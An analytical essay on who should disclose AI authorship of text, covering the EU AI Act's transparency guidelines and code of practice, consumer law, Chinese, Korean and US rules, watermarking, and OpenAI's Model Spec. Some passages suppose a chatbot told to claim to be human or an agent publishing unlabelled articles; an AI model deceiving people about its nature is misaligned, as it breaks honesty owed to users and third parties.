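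The Commission's clearest example is an article on a lifestyle website that compares how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. If AI wrote or altered parts of it, a label must be visible when readers first see the text, and a notice in the website's terms of use is not enough. The site could avoid the label by having someone with relevant knowledge check the article properly, which would help readers more than the label.

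In the May draft, the diet example was "a published academic paper". The Commission may have changed it because it now names peer review as a form of human review, which would exempt most journal articles. Researchers who use AI will therefore mainly have to follow their journals' disclosure rules, not the AI Act's.

A self-published book can also need a label. The Commission gives the example of an AI-generated book on climate change sold online without review by a competent person. Declaring AI use privately to Amazon would not satisfy this duty, because readers never see the declaration.

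### Why most fiction needs no label

The AI Act's transparency rules are mainly meant to prevent deception, manipulation and fraud, and to protect public debate. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, discusses them as a defence of democracy. Undeclared AI authorship of a ghost story may leave readers feeling cheated, but it is unlikely to affect how they vote.

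In July, the final guidelines made it less certain which fiction is exempt from the duty to disclose. The draft had excluded "AI-generated fictional novels or poems in any genre", and any text whose purpose was entirely different from informing the public, such as entertainment. The final guidelines drop both passages and give only "AI-generated fantasy novels" as an example. Under them, a text can also inform the public by communicating opinions. A realistic novel that argues for a change in asylum law communicates opinions, so its exemption is less certain than that of a fantasy novel.

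The European Commission does not explain this change either. It probably did not mean to bring most novels under the rule, since people do not ordinarily say that a novel is published to inform the public. Even if the rule covered political fiction, a traditional publisher could often rely on its own editing for the exemption. Authors who self-publish such novels without a proper review would be most at risk.

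The Act treats film differently from text because its definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video but not text. If a drama includes a realistic AI version of a dead actor, the film company must disclose it, although it may do so in a way that does not spoil the film. A novelist who has AI imitate a dead writer's style has no equivalent duty.

### What consumer law may add

Consumer law applies alongside the AI Act and covers fiction. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics. In the guidelines, the Commission cites the directive for chatbots and other AI services, but not for books.

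The directive arguably covers AI authorship too. It counts method of manufacture among a product's main characteristics, and for a novel that would seem to include whether a person or a model wrote it. A shop that advertises an AI-written romance as "written from the heart by a former nurse", when no such nurse exists, makes a false claim. The seller could be liable if the claim was likely to lead an average consumer to buy a book they would not otherwise have bought. The test does not depend on the seller's intentions, so a publisher whom an author had deceived might also be in breach.

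Silence about AI is harder to challenge, because a seller that says nothing breaks the rule only if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. A name on the cover implies that a person wrote the book, but buyers are used to pen names and ghostwriters. A publisher could therefore argue that undisclosed AI use is no different from undisclosed ghostwriting. The argument is stronger for a celebrity memoir than for a literary first novel.

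The experiments on labels support both sides. Honest labels changed some people's choices in Haverals and Martin's study, but Todasco and Cesare found no clear effect on enjoyment. Neither result would settle a case, because courts judge what an average consumer would do rather than simply counting survey answers.

Amazon may be in a weaker position than most sellers because it already asks Kindle Direct Publishing authors whether their books contain AI-generated text. If an author has declared such text, Amazon cannot say that it did not know or that telling buyers would be difficult. If a court decided that AI authorship was material information, Amazon would have to explain why it did not give buyers the author's answer.

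### The Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, that sets out practical ways to comply. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, will review the code at least every two years.

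Section 1 is for providers and covers marking and detection. It generally requires several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The guidelines, however, allow a single technique if it is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems. For text, neither metadata nor a watermark alone is likely to meet all four conditions.

Section 2 is for deployers and covers labels for deepfakes and public-interest text. It includes advice on where to put a label and how to handle human review, and offers an optional EU icon in three versions. A company may sign either section or both, but cannot pick individual commitments within a section.

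By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, according to the European Commission (2026). There were 266 signatories in all, so 56 had signed both. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Amazon, Hachette, HarperCollins and Veen Bosch & Keuning are not on the list. The book publishers' absence is unsurprising because few of their books need a label.

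The Commission and its advisory AI Board have assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 50. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) says that this gives the code "significantly greater weight". Regulators will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments. Signatories can still be fined, but regulators may count those commitments in their favour when setting the amount.

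A company can lawfully decline to sign the code of practice, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the law, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). It may have to compare its own measures with the code's and answer more requests for information, which could be a considerable burden for a large developer. A small news site that reviews everything it publishes has much less to gain from signing, because it is already exempt from labelling text.

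### China, South Korea, California and New York

Other governments have divided the duty differently.

| Rule | Does it cover text? | Who has duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, but few texts need a visible label | Developers and professional users | In force since 2 August |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | AI services, online platforms and people who post AI content | In force since September 2025 |
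| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Companies that develop AI or offer services based on it | In force since January, with a grace period for fines |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | Developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users | In effect since 2 August |
| New York FAIR News Act | Yes, in news | News organisations | A bill, not a law in force |

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content come closest to a general duty to tell readers when text is AI-generated. An AI writing service must put a notice or symbol at the beginning, middle or end of the text and record the text's origin in the file's metadata. People who post AI content online must declare it. Platforms must check for the metadata and show a label if they find it. If they find none but detect other signs of AI, they must label the content as suspected AI output.

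On a Chinese website for serial fiction, an author who uploads AI-written chapters must therefore declare them, and the site must tell readers. The measures make no exception for fiction or for text that an editor has reviewed. Users may ask for output without a visible label, but the AI service must first explain the user's own duty and must keep a record for at least six months. The measures regulate online services, so they appear not to cover printed novels.

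Requiring platforms to label content they suspect is AI-generated is riskier than requiring authors to declare whether they used AI, because when a detector wrongly flags human work, the platform would publicly label it as AI-generated. A publisher using the same detector could first ask the author for drafts.

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers text but puts the duty on companies that develop AI or offer products based on it. They must tell users that a service uses generative AI and indicate that its output is AI-generated. For most text, a machine-readable mark can be enough if the company also tells the user. A novelist or newspaper that merely uses a chatbot counts as a user and has no duty to pass the information on, so readers may never learn that AI was used. The law allows fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government has promised not to impose them for at least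 the first year, which ends in January 2027.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large developers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio and video, to let users add a visible label, and to offer the public a free detection tool. The legislature moved the start date from January to August 2026. Because the law does not cover text, it could require a mark in an AI-generated book cover or audiobook narration but not in the book's text.

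The New York bill, introduced in early 2026, would require news organisations to label content that generative AI has substantially written and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. The EU lets a publisher choose between reviewing a text and labelling it, while New York would require both.

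## Who should have to disclose: the user, the developer or the model?

The main duty to tell buyers that AI was used should fall on authors and publishers, who usually know how a text was produced and what the buyer expects. Developers can help by marking text and letting others check for the mark, but they can't tell a deceptive use from a harmless one. A model in a chat has little more information about how its text will be used, though a model that publishes the text itself as an agent has more.

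The same four tests apply to the user, the developer and the model: what information each has about how someone will use the text, what each can do to disclose AI use, whether anyone can check that it has done so, and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

### Authors, agents, publishers and shops

An author usually knows best how a book was produced, and can declare AI use in a minute. Other people can check that declaration only indirectly, through drafts, detectors or a watermark. Admitting AI use can also lose the author trust, sales or the contract, so if only authors have to disclose, mostly the honest ones will.

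An agent may have read several drafts but did not see the author write them. An agent can reasonably do no more than ask whether the author used AI, keep the answer, and pass it on to publishers with any doubts. The agent's emails will show whether this was done. An unfounded suspicion harms the author and may end their career.

How much a publisher knows about AI use depends on how it gets the text. If it buys a finished novel, it has only the author's word, though it can ask for drafts before it pays. If it commissions an AI translation, it knows from the start. It can't escape the duty to disclose by having a freelancer run the chatbot, because the European Commission treats a company as the deployer even when contractors operate the AI on its behalf and under its control.

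A shop knows least about how a book was produced, but it controls the page where people decide whether to buy. Anyone can check whether that page has a label. Amazon already has its self-publishing authors' answers about AI-generated content, so displaying them would take very little work.

### Who can prevent the deception most cheaply?

Many legal scholars argue that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can do so at the lowest cost. The American scholar Guido Calabresi made this argument famous in his work on accidents. The cost has to include the damage that the precaution itself does:

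total cost = cost of checking + loss from missed deceptions + loss from wrong labels

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a shop receives 1,000 novels and AI wrote 50 of them. The buyers of each AI novel lose a total of $500 if nobody tells them AI wrote it, and a human author whose book is wrongly labelled as AI-written loses $5,000. Asking authors whether they used AI and showing buyers their answers costs $1 a book, and 30 of the 50 authors who used AI answer honestly. A detector costs $5 a book and catches 95% of the AI novels.

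| What the shop does | Checking | Missed deceptions | Wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Shows authors' answers | $1,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $11,000 |
| Labels whatever a detector flags (1% false positives) | $5,000 | $1,250 | $47,500 | $53,750 |
| Labels whatever a detector flags (0.01% false positives) | $5,000 | $1,250 | $475 | $6,725 |

Asking authors is the cheapest way to get the label right, because they know how they used AI. The very accurate detector seems to do better than the authors' word in the example, but the example leaves out novels that people wrote and AI lightly edited. If these added 128 flags, as in the earlier example of a publisher's 1,000 manuscripts, wrong labels would cost another $640,000. The shop can use the detector to decide which authors' answers to question.

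The argument also assumes that whoever can most easily prevent the harm will respond to the threat of liability. An author with no savings may not, whereas a publisher has assets and a reputation to protect. This is a reason to make the publisher liable to the buyer and let it recover the money from an author who lied. Publishers might then avoid unknown writers, or demand proof that many honest writers never kept. Making a publisher liable only if it failed to ask about AI use or ignored good evidence of it would reduce that risk.

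A self-published book has no publisher, so the shop is the only company with much to lose. EU law gives the shop no duty under Article 50 if it only distributes the book. The European Commission suggests that deployers use their contracts with distributors to ensure that labels reach readers. A large publisher could negotiate such a clause, but a single author is unlikely to get one from Amazon.

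### Should developers mark everything?

A developer marks text before anyone has a reason to hide where it came from. The mark doesn't depend on the author's honesty, and it could reveal AI use that an editor had concealed from the author, as Mia Ballard says happened to her. One change to a company's software covers all its users. One of OpenAI's original worries was losing customers to competitors that didn't mark their text, which wouldn't happen if every developer had to do it.

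The main objection is that a developer marks harmless uses along with deceptive ones. Someone with dyslexia may ask Claude to rewrite a complaint to a landlord, who has no reason to care who chose the words. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, points out that users cannot turn the mark off. An employer with access to the detector could reject an applicant for using help that the job advertisement did not forbid.

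Detection also raises a privacy problem. Anthropic says that nobody can trace its watermark to a person, which protects the writer of an anonymous text, but a positive result on a signed letter shows that the person named probably used Claude. Restricting access to the detector limits this harm but also stops buyers from checking what they have paid for. As a compromise, a publisher could have a manuscript checked if the author has agreed to this in the contract. Authors would then know about the check before they submitted anything, and nobody could check private letters.

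In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026), who writes about technical documentation, thinks developers' marks do too little for readers because a detector cannot reach someone "who never knew to run it". The AI Act says that people must get clear information about marked content by the time they are first exposed to it. The European Commission's July guidelines define first exposure as the moment when a person wants to verify the content and opens the detection tool. By that definition, someone who reads an entire marked novel without suspecting AI use has not yet been exposed to it.

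Ball is right that this is a strained reading, but showing readers a label on every marked text would make the exposure of harmless uses much worse. Ball makes a more modest proposal, that developers explain beside the button that generates a text whether the output carries a mark and who can check it. That would help honest users more than readers.

Marking also can't cover every model that people run on their own computers, so a determined writer can avoid it while careless and innocent writers keep using marked chatbots. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the first draft of the EU's code of practice would have imposed firm obligations on signatories that supply models separately from finished systems. The final code makes marking voluntary for them. A stricter code would not have solved the problem, since people can change a downloaded model's software. Marking is still worthwhile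 because many users will choose the most convenient tool, but it works better as a check on authors' statements than as a replacement for them.

The code also encourages developers to provide tools for adding visible labels, so that publishers that want to disclose AI use don't have to design their own.

### What could a model itself do?

The least demanding duty is for a system to disclose that it is an AI. EU law already requires developers to build this disclosure into systems that converse with people. Under paragraph 36 of the European Commission's guidelines, the notice must suit the setting, for example a chatbot's opening message or a label at the top of an email from an AI agent. Under paragraph 40, one prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused.

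This duty does well on all four tests. The question is in the chat, the model can answer it, testers can ask it thousands of times, and an unnecessary "I'm an AI" does almost no harm. But the duty doesn't help someone who buys a novel, because it covers only direct exchanges, not text that another person passes on. A reader who pastes a page into a chatbot and asks "Did you write this?" is asking a different question, and the chatbot's answer is a guess based on style because it generally can't see other users' chats.

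OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models not to mislead users or third parties by default, whether by making false statements or by withholding important facts. Users, or businesses that have built products on the model, can override this default with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning a change to that exception.

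One of OpenAI's examples is a chatbot named Fred, whose owner has told it to hide that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks about this, OpenAI approves of Fred replying that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". That reply is untrue about the model, but it would probably satisfy paragraph 40 because it discloses that Fred is software. On its own, OpenAI's honesty rule would also let a business tell Fred to claim to be human. However, OpenAI ranks applicable law above instructions from businesses and users, so in the EU the model should still disclose that it is an AI.

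A model could also remind users of disclosure rules. An author who says "I'm uploading this to Kindle tonight" may not know that Amazon requires a declaration. OpenAI's rule that models should volunteer anything a user might find "surprising or consequential" seems to support telling them. A needless reminder wastes a few seconds, but a wrong one could do more harm, and mistakes are possible because journals' rules differ and change. Users would soon stop noticing a reminder under every paragraph, a problem that the European Commission calls "banner blindness" when discussing AI notices. A single reminder when the user first mentions publishing would be more useful to forgetful authors, though it would have no effect on dishonest ones.

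Refusing to help is harder to justify, because a model rarely has evidence of deception unless the user states it. A user might ask for a letter assuring a publisher that no AI worked on a novel the model has just written. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to help someone copy a doctor's signature for an insurance claim. But it also tells them to assume good intentions and not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and it relies on its usage policies to address much of the misuse of their output. The false letter seems closer to the signature case, because the user has revealed its purpose.

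A refusal in such a case would be right but easy to get around. The user could leave out the reason, write the letter themselves or use another model. If developers trained models to refuse more broadly, the models would also refuse legitimate requests, such as one for a scene in which a student lies about an essay.

### Is a model lying when it ghostwrites?

People don't usually call it a lie when a chatbot drafts a first-person essay for someone. A lie is normally a false statement meant to deceive the listener, and the chatbot gives its draft to the user, who knows where the words came from. If the essay says "I grew up on a farm", the user, not the chatbot, makes that claim to readers. OpenAI similarly allows a model to invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user does not expect them to be true.

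This view considers only the user, though, while OpenAI's default also protects third parties. Three requests test how far it holds:

- An author asks for a chapter and doesn't say what it is for.
- An author says that the publisher bans AI text, and asks for a chapter to submit anyway.
- An author asks for a signed statement that no AI wrote the chapter.

The ordinary request for a chapter involves no lie, and the author may still declare the AI use later. When the author mentions the ban, the chapter still contains no lie, but the model would be giving the author the means to carry out a deception they have described. Human ghostwriters can be at fault in the same way, as the court found in the Milton Berle case.

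The signed statement is worse because it is false, as the chat itself proves, and serves only to mislead the publisher. The defence of ghostwriting therefore works for ordinary requests but fails once the user reveals the deception.

So many self-published novels contain undeclared AI text that some deception is predictable, even when users don't mention it. This gives the developer, which serves millions of people, a reason to take a precaution that covers them all, such as marking AI text. But it doesn't show that a particular person asking for a chapter plans to deceive readers, so it doesn't justify treating every novelist as a suspect.

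### Why a model's duty is its developer's duty

A model can't pay a fine, sign a contract or appear in court. Its developer chooses the training and standing instructions that produce its behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", which in effect makes it a manufacturer's specification for a product. Only OpenAI can set the document's highest-ranking rules, and the company tells its models to pursue no goals beyond those that follow from their instructions. EU law similarly requires the provider to design an AI system so that people are told they are talking to an AI.

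Models don't give the same answer every time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. A law requiring models never to claim to be human would therefore have to define when the developer had failed. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. Because OpenAI wrote both the Spec and the tests, a regulator would want tests of its own.

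Rare failures take many tests to find. If a model wrongly claims to be human in a share *q* of chats, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent tests is:

chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a model fails in one of every 1,000 chats, a regulator would need about 3,000 test chats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is practical for a direct question with a clear right answer. Testing whether a model refuses to help with deception is much harder, because people can disguise the same request in many ways.

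Placing the duty on the developer also requires deciding who counts as one. According to the European Commission, a company that retrains an existing AI system and sells the result under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. But a novelist who removes the reminders and refusals from a downloaded model for personal use has not put a product on the market, so there may be no company that can make that model disclose anything.

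### When an agent publishes the text

An AI agent can research an article, write it and post it on a website. It then has information that a chatbot usually lacks, including the site's address, the byline and sometimes instructions that show whether a person will read the article before it appears. The article may reach readers before anyone has adopted the words as their own, which makes ghostwriting a much weaker defence.

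In its guidelines, the European Commission says that AI agents dealing with people must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a developer can't predict when its agent will meet people, it must design the agent to make these disclosures whenever contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines define an interaction as a two-way exchange, so an agent that answers readers' comments is covered, but one that posts an article and never replies probably isn't.

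The duty to add a visible label applies only to professional users, so a hobbyist could apparently let an agent fill a personal blog with articles without a visible label. The articles would still need the developer's machine-readable mark.

OpenAI's default rule against misleading people covers third parties, so an agent should not invent a human byline on its own initiative. OpenAI also prohibits deception by agents unless their instructions explicitly authorise it. That exception is too wide for publishing, because the deception harms someone other than the person who authorises it.

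A better default would be for agents to label everything they publish until a named person confirms that they have reviewed the text and accept responsibility for it. A regulator could check this by running the agent on a test site. An unnecessary label would usually do little harm, since the agent's owner could remove it after a proper review. The owner could still avoid the label by lying about the review or pasting the text in by hand, but would then be deliberately deceiving readers.

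### A novel, a translation and an agent's article

| Test | AI novel by an author who hides it | Post-edited translation | Article that an agent publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows its origin? | The author | The publisher | The person who set up the agent |
| Who can tell the reader? | The publisher or shop | The publisher, on the title page | The agent, in the article |
| What can others check? | Drafts and any watermark | The publisher's contract with the translation agency | The agent's activity records and test runs |
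| Who suffers from a wrong label? | The author | The translator and the publisher | The site's owner |
| Who should have the main duty? | The author to declare; the publisher or shop to tell buyers | The publisher | The person who set up the agent |

The novel is the hardest case because the author knows most about how it was written and has the most to gain by not disclosing AI use. A model could show the author the disclosure rules, and a watermark might later reveal that a declaration was false. Neither helps if the author used a model at home that doesn't watermark its output, so the publisher still has to ask for drafts.

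The translation is the easiest case. The publisher should have the main duty to disclose because it chose the method, expects to save money by it and controls the title page. Its contract and invoices are also better evidence of how the book was translated than any detector's result. The model can add little, since translating a novel is a legitimate task and the user has no need to conceal anything in the request. A freelance post-editor shouldn't have the main duty either, because they can't decide what the publisher prints, though they could refuse a credit that overstated their role.

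Responsibility for disclosing AI authorship of the agent's article should stay with the person who gave the instructions, even if that person never read the result. The developer has a larger role than with the other two texts because it can build in the label. If a small company's agent posts incorrect health advice overnight, readers will see a default label before any employee has seen the mistake.

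### Who proposes what

Most existing proposals divide the work between several parties. They disagree mainly about how much to ask of shops and platforms.

| Who holds the position | What developers should do | What authors or publishers should do | What shops or platforms should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU, in its law and code | Mark text and offer detection | Label unreviewed public-interest text | Help voluntarily |
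| China's government | Label text and add metadata | Declare AI text when posting it | Check for AI text and label it |
| CEATL, for translators | No specific task | State any use of generative AI on the book | No specific task |
| The Authors Guild | No specific task | Tell the publisher or shop | Show buyers the answer |
| Ball | Explain the marks to users | No specific task | No specific task |

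For books, the Authors Guild's division of duties fits the four tests best, since authors supply the information only they have and shops put it where buyers will see it. It needs random checks, or it will reward authors who lie. The EU's marks could support those checks if publishers had access to the detectors. A narrower version of CEATL's rule would suit commissioned translations, where the publisher already knows the facts.

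China's system requires the most of platforms and can alert readers to AI use even when an author doesn't disclose it, but human writing can be wrongly labelled as AI-generated. The EU's code only encourages platforms to offer a standard AI icon when people upload content, according to Slaughter and May. That would make disclosure easier for authors who want to disclose AI use, but others can ignore the icon.

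Sharing a duty also makes it harder to decide who is liable when disclosure fails. The EU's code tells developers to make their marks hard to remove and to forbid removal in their terms of use, but doesn't make them responsible for customers who break those terms. Slaughter and May warns that if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it online, it could be hard to tell who is liable and how to divide the blame. The same problem would arise if someone stripped the marks from a novel.

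Dividing liability by what each party knew and controlled would settle many of these cases. A developer would be liable for failing to mark its output, an author for a false declaration, and a shop for withholding what it had been told. If an author generated a novel on a home computer, lied to a publisher that had asked the right questions, and supplied convincing fake drafts, only the author would be at fault, so the buyer might have no one else to claim against.
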